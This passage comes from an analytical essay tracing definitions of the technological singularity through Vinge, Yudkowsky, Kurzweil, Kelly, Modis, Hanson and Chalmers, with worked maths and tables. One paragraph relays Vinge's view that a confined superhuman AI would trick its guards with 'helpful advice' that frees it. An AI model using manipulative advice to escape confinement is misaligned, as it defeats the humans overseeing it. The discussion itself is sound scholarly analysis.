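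This suggests a stricter definition, in which the singularity is the date when useful foresight falls to zero. This definition is coherent, and anyone could look for evidence of such a date by checking whether the period forecasters can usefully predict is getting shorter. Vinge reported something similar about novelists, who could once set stories millions of years ahead and now found the unknowable arriving "soon." But he also compared the singularity to a shock wave that moves closer as we accelerate, which makes its position depend on where people are and how fast they are moving.

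The limit also depends on who is forecasting. On two of Vinge's four routes, the superhuman minds are people with better brains or closer links to computers, and they would not reach a limit on prediction when their own intelligence rose. If the change were gradual, it might not surprise even people whose intelligence stayed the same. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that large companies already make products that no single person fully understands, and that the singularity had in a sense already happened, which would mean that people went through it without noticing a break.

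### If nothing about the future is knowable

Vinge's strongest statement of the claim is in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995. He said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. If this is literally true, nobody has a reason to expect paradise, extinction, or normal life after it. Trying to influence the outcome would also be pointless, since nobody could tell whether a given action would make it better or worse.

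The claim is also self-undermining. To say that the human era will end is already to say something about what happens afterwards, and the 1993 paper contains many other such statements. Vinge thought that human extinction was possible, that the new minds would communicate over very fast networks, and that under the best conditions people might live as long as the universe allowed. He was particularly confident that superhuman machines could not be safely confined, as Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed in order to use their results. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He was predicting what a superhuman mind would achieve without knowing what its advice would be.

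Ignorance alone is not a reason to be careful. A warning about superhuman intelligence needs at least some general knowledge, for example that most possible arrangements of the world would be bad for people. Similarly, a woman with a comfortable house would refuse to exchange it for the unknown contents of a sealed box because she knows that most things that fit into a box are worth less than a house. If she knew nothing at all about the contents, not even this, she would have no more reason to refuse than to accept.

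Vinge did not hold that the post-human world was literally unknowable. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and had little objection to "qualitatively less understandable." Vinge said he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting he had no business doing so.

The weaker wording avoids the objection but claims much less. Hanson complained a few days later that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." This is a little unfair, because a change that people can't understand is more specific than a big change. But the weaker wording can't be used to date the singularity unless it specifies what becomes less understandable and by how much.

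In the same discussion, Hal Finney used insects as an example of partial understanding, pointing out that they deal with people fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have lived alongside us with great success. Their instincts contain a crude model of human behaviour that is accurate about the few things it covers. Finney's example counts against the argument, often made, that we will understand nothing about superhuman minds because they will be to us as we are to insects.

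The comparison is less reassuring than it might seem, because insects owe these instincts to a very long history of living among larger animals, and people have no such history with superhuman minds. A forecast can also be right most of the time and still leave out the event that matters most, as a cockroach's model of people leaves out the invention of insecticide.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

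Yudkowsky made the idea of partial prediction more precise with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did. So its programmers, who were much weaker players, must have given up the ability to predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this as a general rule about building a player better than yourself.

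The programmers still knew that the program would steer towards winning positions. The stronger they made it, the less they knew about its next move and the more confident they could be that it would win. Yudkowsky called this combination Vingean uncertainty and explicitly said it contradicts the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that you can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and that you, having no idea which it will choose, give each a probability of 5 percent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. At every turn you have the same expectations about both players' next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

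When Deep Blue makes a surprising move that looks poor, you conclude that it calculated something you missed, and your hopes of winning fall. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder, and your hopes rise. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out every possible game, so they would not revise their beliefs this way. People do because they can judge that a player is strong without being able to repeat its calculations.

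The principle does not apply to very simple, closed domains. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise us by playing it better than a human can.

Unpredictability also varies with the domain. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, considered a novice playing against a powerful chess program. She can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but she knows it will not knock the board over. She could not be sure of that with a machine that could act in the wider world.

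Some researchers have treated the remaining problem as a technical one. By Vinge's principle, an AI system that designs a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It therefore needs to be able to reason about the successor in general terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they concluded that the program would play to win. This is called Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made it one of four topics in their programme for designing highly reliable AI systems. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the main line of work on formalising it is slow and only just beginning.

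### What stays unpredictable

The chess example works because everybody knows that Deep Blue's moves are meant to win. Suppose you don't know whether a very strong player wants to win or, as in some variants of the game, to lose all his pieces. His skill makes an extreme result more likely, but you can't tell which one. If a superhuman mind's goals are unknown, Vingean uncertainty lets us predict only that it will probably get what it wants. Yudkowsky adds that some means are useful for almost any goal. A person who found an alien machine that efficiently gathered and distributed energy could recognise it as a product of intelligence without knowing its purpose. This supports some general forecasts, but they fall far short of describing the world that would result.

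Knowing the goal is not always enough to predict the result. If two programs of equal strength play each other, both play to win, but the result is uncertain. A world with several competing superhuman minds might be similarly unpredictable.

Knowing a system's goal also may not help us predict things the goal doesn't mention. You can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will win and have no idea where a particular pawn will end up. This hardly matters to a chess player, but people living through a transformation by superhuman minds are in the pawn's position, and the goal may not settle their main question.

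A good deal of unpredictability therefore remains, but how much depends on the question. It also doesn't give the singularity a single date. By this standard, people lost the ability to foresee the best chess moves in the 1990s, and they have lost or will lose it in other fields at other times. To identify one singularity, a definition has to specify which fields count, such as scientific research or government, and how much worse forecasts about them have to become.

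### The event horizon as a point of no return

Heads of AI companies have revived the event horizon image for a different purpose. In February 2025, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that we are past the event horizon and "the takeoff has started."

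They seem to mean that there is no way back. An event horizon does have this feature, since nothing that crosses one can return, but whether people can go back is independent of whether they can foresee what will happen. A man who has jumped off a high diving board can't go back, but he knows where he will land. A gambler may be unable to predict the next hand and still be free to leave the table.

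After claiming in his essay to be past the horizon, Altman forecast that systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. By Vinge's definition, someone who can still make such forecasts has not reached the singularity. Altman also wrote that the singularity happens bit by bit and that progress looks steep ahead and flat behind, which fits a moving limit better than a boundary that people cross once.

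Vinge argued separately from his claim about prediction that people could not stop the process. He thought every advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. On this view, no point of no return still lay ahead, because competition was already driving the process in 1993. He also thought people could still set the initial conditions, as someone might with an avalanche.

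The claim that we have passed a point of no return is coherent, because it would be false if governments, companies or the public could still realistically prevent the outcome. But it is difficult for people living through it to establish. Its truth depends partly on what people will be able and willing to do in the coming years, just as the position of a black hole's horizon depends partly on what happens later. Neither Musk nor Altman could have observed those later events in 2025.

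## 1999–2012: Kurzweil's exponential curves and the multiplying definitions

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the singularity a measured curve and a year. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his book of 1999, he argued that technology speeds up for the same reason that evolution does. He called this the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out roughly as follows:

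1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next stage, so its progress speeds up exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, and the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.
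4. As one method nears its limit, another takes over, so growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence was the computing speed that $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century, spanning five successive technologies from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The speed doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by the end of the century.

Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that the first twenty years' worth would take fourteen years and the next twenty only seven. The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his own book, that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if we take it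 literally. If every interval were half the last, the total would be 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... = 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028.

But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress at the starting rate would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more slowly than by halving, and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite at any finite date. Kurzweil's rounded figures happen to look like the start of a halving series, whose sum does have a limit.

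### A finite curve and an apparent rupture

Kurzweil defined the singularity in 2005 as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He stated that growth stays finite and that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture." In his view, the change will look like a rupture only to people whose brains have no technological enhancement, because those who have merged with machines will think fast enough to keep up.

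For the curve itself, Kurzweil preferred a law of growth between the exponential and the hyperbolic:

dA/dt = cA log A

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c log A. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Under the hyperbola with r = 2, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the rate by ten, but under Kurzweil's law it only adds a fixed amount, so A eventually outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite.

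The curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers in 2001 obeys this law, if we measure A in a suitably small unit. In year y, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and it would be about four months in 2100. (The general formula that Kurzweil printed in the same essay is different. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential.)

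Kurzweil used such curves to predict dates. In the 2001 essay, he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. In the 2005 book, he dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence built that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the law and the date. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, reports that he predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. She describes his singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human abilities in all domains. But she also quotes an exchange in which Kurzweil agrees that a neural network will have the processing power to exceed all human capabilities by 2029. If surpassing people were enough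 for a singularity, the two dates would be nearly the same. The sixteen-year gap makes more sense if the singularity is the merger of people with machines, as the book's subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*, suggests.

### Why an exponential has no special point

Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve." Suppose a technology doubles every five years, and one observer plots its history in 2000 and another in 2030. Each scales the vertical axis so that the level in that year just fits on the page.

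| Years before the observer's present | Level seen from 2000 | Level seen from 2030 | Height on either chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 4 | 256 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 16 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 0 | 64 | 4,096 | 100% |

The two charts are identical except for the numbers on the axes. Both show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb just before the observer's present. The observer in 2030 sees the year 2000 as part of the flat stretch, although it was at the top of the climb on the earlier chart. The charts match because moving thirty years along an exponential multiplies every value by the same number, here 64, and redrawing the axis cancels this out.

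*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) identifies the rate of progress as the function that is supposed to become singular in Kurzweil's case. But the rate of change of an exponential is another exponential with the same doubling time, so looking at the rate of progress instead of its level doesn't produce a singularity.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, his website. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever anyone looks back along an exponential curve. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's graph in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening that year. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument applies to any observer. Kelly also reproduced drawings by Philip Winston in which the vertical part of the curve moves each time Winston extends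 it by ten years.

Kelly did think something important was coming. He regarded language as "a singularity of sorts," but thought the people acquiring it could not have noticed, because each step was small. In his view, people recognise such a transition only afterwards. This is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's view that the break exists only for unenhanced people who watch it happen.

Kurzweil's double exponential partly escapes the objection. Its doubling time shrinks, so the two observers' charts would no longer match exactly, and someone could define the singularity as, for example, the year the doubling time falls below six months. But that threshold would be arbitrary, because nothing in the equation makes six months more important than five or seven.

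### Fixing the point with a threshold

Within a few months, Kurzweil (2006) answered Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He accepted that an exponential curve looks the same at every point and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that the level a technology has reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million about a decade later, the curve had the same shape but the effects were far greater.

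This is a good reply to the argument about axes. If you heat a pan of water steadily, the temperature curve has no special point, but the water still boils at 100 degrees because of the properties of water. Similarly, an absolute threshold can pick out a date on an exponential if something outside the curve makes the threshold important.

The obvious candidate is the date when total machine computation exceeds the capacity of all human brains. It is reasonably definite, and measurement errors don't move it far. Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a hundredfold error in the cost of brain-like computing would shift his dates by only about six years. But he expected machines to pass this threshold in the early 2030s, more than ten years before his singularity. He chose a billion times human capacity instead, though a million or a trillion times would have fit his description about as well. On the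 2001 curve, each thousandfold increase in the threshold delays the date by roughly seven years in the 2040s.

It is also unclear what would change when machines crossed such a threshold. Kurzweil agreed that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. Data centres could carry out more calculations than all human brains combined while mostly rendering films, and human life might barely change. The singularity would then have happened according to the threshold definition, but not according to Kurzweil's 2005 definition.

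A point is a threshold if something starts to behave differently there, as water does at 100°C. The point at which AI systems can carry on AI research without people might qualify, because the number of human researchers would no longer limit the feedback loop. But that is Good's idea, and an exponential trend helps only to guess the date.

In the same reply, Kurzweil wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant." This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 chapter, which explains the word with a graph of 1/x. It also moves him from the growth sense to a mild version of the prediction sense. He thought people could work out a good deal about life after the singularity, though with difficulty. Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff" and noted that the beginning and end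 of such a transition may be open to debate. Kurzweil's singularity seems coherent when read this way, as a period with vague edges, and the precise year adds very little to it.

### Exponential or S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis accepted much of Kurzweil's data and rejected the curve. He argued that nothing in nature stays exponential, and that natural growth follows a logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve. If L is the ceiling, the equation is

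dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)

While A is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches L, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. In the table, both curves start at 1 and initially double each period. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
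| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in most historical data. An observer at that stage could not tell which curve the data followed, even though one is about to level off. Modis argued that a process at what Kurzweil calls the knee may grow only about another hundredfold.

Kurzweil had already allowed for S-curves. In essays reissued as *Celebrating* for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, Kurzweil (2020) describes overall exponential growth as a cascade of S-curves, with each new method starting as the old one matures. This happened several times in computing. But a cascade is exponential only if each method raises the ceiling by about the same multiple and arrives about as quickly as the last. If each method added the same amount instead, growth would be linear. The cascade therefore explains how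 exponential growth can outlast any one technology, but doesn't show that it will.

Modis's own method, fitting S-curves, has accuracy problems, which he acknowledged. The programs that fit the curves tend to place the ceiling too low, so later data will often exceed it, and a defender of logistic growth can always reply that the true ceiling is higher. Even so, the two hypotheses predict different intervals between major historical milestones. If growth is logistic, the intervals should stop shrinking and eventually lengthen.

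Unlike an exponential, a logistic curve also has a special point, halfway to the ceiling, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. Rescaling the axes does not change the date of that point. If Modis was right, the history of technology does have a privileged moment, but it comes when acceleration ends.

### The hyperbola in Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts span far more time than his computing charts. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, from the origin of life (or, in one version, the Milky Way) to recent inventions. The vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. To answer the charge that he had picked the events himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.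 He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis had derived from such lists.

Kurzweil described what these charts measure as growing exponentially. But he told Kelly that exponential growth makes a straight line when the time axis is linear, and these charts have a logarithmic time axis. He also insisted that growth stays finite. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who has studied von Foerster's population curve, reanalysed the milestones Kurzweil had published and found that the best-fitting curve was a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2029. It fits them very closely. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027.

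This also complicates Kelly's objection, because a hyperbola has one special date, and every observer who uses the same data should find the same one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the wait after each milestone is half the time remaining until 2029. A milestone in 1829 would be followed by others in 1929, 1979, 2004 and 2016, with infinitely many more before 2029. An observer in 1800 who plotted the same series would have seen the waits level off at about 115 years rather than shrink towards zero at his own present.

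In practice an observer in 1800 would have made his own list, probably including many inventions from the 1780s that nobody now considers milestones, because people remember the recent past in more detail. Kurzweil's fifteen lists all come from modern authors writing at roughly the same time, so combining them does not remove this bias. The bias would lead us to expect a critical date just a few decades after the authors compiled their lists. Kelly may therefore be right about the milestone chart, though for a different reason than with exponentials.

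Korotayev read the critical date as an inflection point that begins a long slowdown, as with other curves of this kind. World population growth slowed in roughly this way, but the milestones can't show that it will happen again. A hyperbola has to stop fitting the data before its critical date, and we can't tell from the fit whether slower growth, steady exponential growth or a collapse will follow. In the simplified example, the world in October 2026 should be seeing a milestone comparable to the industrial revolution about once a year, but historians have no agreed way to judge whether it is.

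### Three schools

By this time people were using the word "singularity" for quite different claims. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) starts with a point where existing models are no longer valid, and adds that there are several other useful ways to understand it. Kurzweil remarks in one of the reissued essays that the singularity has many different definitions.

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

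| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology speeds up, while people expect it to advance in a straight line | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when it will cross important thresholds |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than anything that ordinary technology would produce | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
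| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence create a feedback loop | The loop runs away, and intelligence rises enormously in a short time |

The core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thought that they support each other. For example, accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will build a mind smarter than ours. But the strong claims tend to conflict. If computing follows a smooth curve through 2045 and beyond, people can predict at least one important fact about the world after smarter minds exist, and those minds haven't sped progress up beyond the old trend. The strong event-horizon claim also rules out predicting that intelligence will race towards physical limits.

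Kurzweil's work has this problem. His 2001 forecasts of the price of computing continue to 2059, and his 2005 book predicts that by 2100 the machine portion of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. By then, he says, scientists would think millions of times faster than they do now. It would be surprising if their improvements to computers followed a trend drawn from twentieth-century calculators. His law allows for some feedback, since better computers help design their successors, but he estimated the strength of that feedback from a period when people did most of the designing.

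### Singularities as changes of growth regime

Hanson (2008) defined a singularity differently, as an "overwhelming departure from prior trends," followed by rapid and uneven change. By this definition, singularities have already happened. He saw the history of the human economy as a series of exponential periods, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before.

| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
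|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double in three weeks to three months. Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause, because they could replace human workers and factories could produce them far faster than people raise children.

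This definition handles Kelly's objection well because it identifies the singularity with a change from one exponential to another, and not with a point on a single exponential, where no point is special. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, each period is a straight line and the transition is a bend between two lines. Redrawing the axes cannot move the bend to another date. The definition also has a clear test, since economists could measure whether the doubling time had fallen from years to weeks.

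Hanson's definition, however, leaves out most of what other writers meant by "singularity". His transitions need not involve minds greater than ours or designs that people can't understand. At least two have already happened, although the word suggests a unique event. Two transitions are also very little evidence from which to estimate the size of a third. A series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, looks a lot like a hyperbola when plotted over a long period, so patchy data about the remote past may not distinguish Hanson's account from Korotayev's.

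### Incoherent or only ambiguous?

Sandberg grouped most of his nine meanings under three headings that closely match Yudkowsky's schools, but some of the meanings fit badly. One is a "complexity disaster," in which an increasingly interconnected world becomes unstable and enters a crisis. Another is the inflection point of a logistic curve, as in Modis's and Korotayev's work. Progress starts to slow down at that point, whereas another meaning on Sandberg's list is the date when progress becomes infinite.

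Amnon Eden and his co-editors used the plural in the title of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) for this reason. They separated two outcomes: artificial minds surpassing people, and people enhancing themselves into something more than human. They also set out an "argument from acceleration." Its premises are that technology has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades, and that if it does, it will radically transform our bodies, minds and societies. The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely. The argument doesn't involve infinity, a limit on prediction or machines that design machines. At most it supports a singularity in Kurzweil's broad sense, and a reader who takes it as evidence for an intelligence explosion has changed the meaning of "singularity" between the premises and the conclusion.

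A word can have several meanings and still be coherent. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money, and both meanings are clear. Suppose that in 2040 the world economy starts to double every two months because companies run billions of copies of software workers, none of them cleverer than a capable person. Hanson would call this a singularity. Good and Vinge would not, because Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's requires a mind greater than human. They could settle a disagreement about whether "the singularity" had happened by saying what each of them meant.

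Hardly any of the definitions on these lists contradict themselves, although several are vague. Contradictions appear when a writer combines them, for example by using a smooth curve to date the singularity to 2045, claiming that nobody can see past that date, and then using the same curve to predict the price of computing in 2059.

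## 2010–2024: Philosophers restate the argument without infinity

In his 2010 article, David Chalmers distinguished a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences) from a very strict one (a point where speed and intelligence become infinite). He adopted a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion that comes about because machines design better machines, and argued for it premise by premise. A singularity in this sense doesn't require anything to become infinite, and people might be able to forecast much of what follows it.

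### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Chalmers used three labels:

- AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless a "defeater" intervenes, people will build AI before long.
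2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These are long periods for an explosion, but they make the premises easier to defend. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

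Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect AI at all. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. For this argument, he counted only behaviour as intelligence, so the machines didn't have to be conscious.

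The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children, and simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms almost always have room for improvement, so Chalmers expects that at least one route to AI will be extendible. A small extension is enough, because AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

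From there Chalmers relies on Good's reasoning, which he applies to each new machine in turn.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are nuclear war, a legal ban, an energy shortage, or machines that decide they would be better off without successors. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater.

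If "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be the empty claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoids this by not counting failures of ability as defeaters. If well-supplied, motivated machines tried to design better ones and could not, his argument would be wrong. But he admits that shortages are hard to classify. We can say that a laboratory without enough electricity has a capacity it can't use, or that it lacks the capacity. If we always chose the first description, hardly any evidence could count against the argument.

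### When improvements compound

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that when a system's intelligence increases, its ability to design intelligent systems increases at least in proportion.

Suppose the first AI+ scores 100 on a suitable scale and designs a successor that is 10 percent better. If the thesis holds, each successor can do the same, and the gains compound. A hundredfold improvement then takes 49 generations. If the thesis fails, the gains may shrink, as in Chalmers's example of 10 percent followed by 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The table adds two slower declines.

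| Percentage gain per generation, starting at 10% | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 259 | 11,739 | None |
| Each gain is 1% smaller than the last | 249 | 4,465 | About 1.7 million |
| Each gain is 5% smaller than the last | 216 | 603 | About 700 |
| Each gain is half the last | 121 | 121 | About 121 |

A ceiling does not rule out a singularity in Chalmers's sense if it is high enough. If each gain is 1 percent smaller than the last, machines eventually reach about 17,000 times their starting level. If each is 5 percent smaller, they reach only seven times their starting level. The two cases are still fairly close after ten generations, so early progress would be a poor guide to which one we were in. Chalmers recognises that the thesis may not hold forever, but he needs it to hold only for some type of system and for enough generations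 to reach AI++.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that fairly small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important.

The thesis also doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligent," as a parody of Good's argument shows. Chalmers heard the parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley and repeated it in a 2012 reply to his critics. Suppose we could teach someone to be a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that we may be unable to train the first superteacher, and that the limits of human brains would probably make the gains shrink. This reply is reasonable, but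 it means that Good's argument also depends on facts about machines, so its logical form alone can't establish its conclusion.

The thesis is about generations and doesn't mention years. If each generation took one year, a steady 10 percent gain would be ordinary exponential growth, which has no special point. To get from AI+ to AI++ quickly, Chalmers separately assumes that these machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. His singularity is a definite period only because he defines it as starting at AI+ and ending at AI++. The start is a little uncertain, since he allows that a self-improving system might begin the process below human level.

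### What remains without infinity

Chalmers did describe an infinite version, which combines the intelligence explosion with the speed explosion. If each doubling of speed also brought a 10 percent gain in intelligence, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. He wrote that this process would truly deserve the name "singularity."

Chalmers accepted that the known laws of physics rule out a mathematical singularity, and that a finite supply of energy would rule it out even without those laws. But human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the same process might still take machines far beyond people in a relatively short time. He thought this was similar enough to a singularity that the name was "not altogether inappropriate."

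The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise far beyond human level, from an "intelligence singularity", infinite intelligence in finite time. He agreed that physics will probably prevent a singularity, but thought turning the whole planet into the most efficient possible computer would reasonably approximate one. If engineering problems stopped the process much earlier, the result might only be a faster period of growth, like the ones in Hanson's account.

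"Approximation" is a misleading word here, because a thousand times human intelligence is no closer to infinity than twice human intelligence is. The important quantity is how far the ceiling lies above human intelligence. Chalmers has therefore changed the subject if it was a date at which progress becomes infinite, but if it was Good's intelligence explosion, which never involved infinity, he has returned to it and made it clearer. In 2012 he recalled that when he first met the word "singularity" in 1997, he was attracted by the thought of all of history converging at one point. He had taken this to be crucial, and was a little disappointed that later discussions paid less attention to it.

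### Whether intelligence can be put in order

Everything so far assumes that we can compare the intelligence of different systems. Chalmers acknowledges that AI+ and AI++ do not make sense without this assumption. A critic who rejects it is therefore questioning whether the concept is coherent, not just whether the event is likely.

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this criticism of Kurzweil and of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that both seem to assume that intelligence is a one-dimensional property and that intelligent agents are well-ordered in the mathematical sense, but neither discusses intelligence at any length. In a well-ordered set, one of any two members ranks above the other, and every group of members has a lowest one.

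The argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If machine A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, and machine B scores 3 and 9, neither is more intelligent until somebody decides how much each ability counts. But a machine that scores 10 in both is ahead of A and B however we weigh the two abilities. Similarly, "better than every human at every intellectual task" has a clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions, and this is roughly how Good defined an ultraintelligent machine.

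The objection is more serious for the steps in between. Successive machines might get better at mathematics but worse at negotiation, and then we could not say that each was more intelligent than the last. The proportionality thesis also requires a measure of how much more intelligent one machine is than another, as well as a ranking. Knowing that one machine is better than another at everything doesn't tell us whether it is 10 percent or 50 percent more intelligent. The definition of AI++ has the same problem, because it requires comparing the gap between a machine and a person with the gap between a person and a mouse.

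In reply, Chalmers replaced intelligence in the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is some capacity we care about that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability.

More formally, let G(x) be the level of G in system x, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. The argument needs two assumptions:

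- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create a system with more G than we have.
- Among the systems that descend from ours, one with d times as much G has at least d times as much G′.

If the first machine has d times as much G as we do, each later generation can multiply G by at least d. After n generations, G is at least d^n times our level. With d = 1.1, G rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. H may rise more slowly. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations.

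This reply seems to answer the charge of incoherence, because it doesn't require anyone to say how intelligent a machine is overall. It also separates questions that are easy to confuse when we speak only of "intelligence". Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to rise with G than the capacity to be happy is. He adds that machines could still cause an explosion of happiness if the ability to create happy systems rises with G.

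Choosing G involves a trade-off, however. A narrow capacity, such as finding faster ways to sort a list, is easy to measure but unlikely to amplify itself for long, while a broad one, such as designing AI systems in general, is more likely to amplify itself, but it is hard to say what 10 percent more of it would be. The choice of scale also matters, and Chalmers concedes that the original argument would fail on some rescaled measures, perhaps a logarithmic one. The reply also allows many possible singularities, one for each choice of H. Two observers could agree that theorem-proving had exploded and political judgement had not, and still disagree about whether "the" singularity had happened.

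### Objections from the 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's article. By his count, about fifteen endorsed a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, and about ten were sceptical. Only three of the seven firmest sceptics examined his premises in detail.

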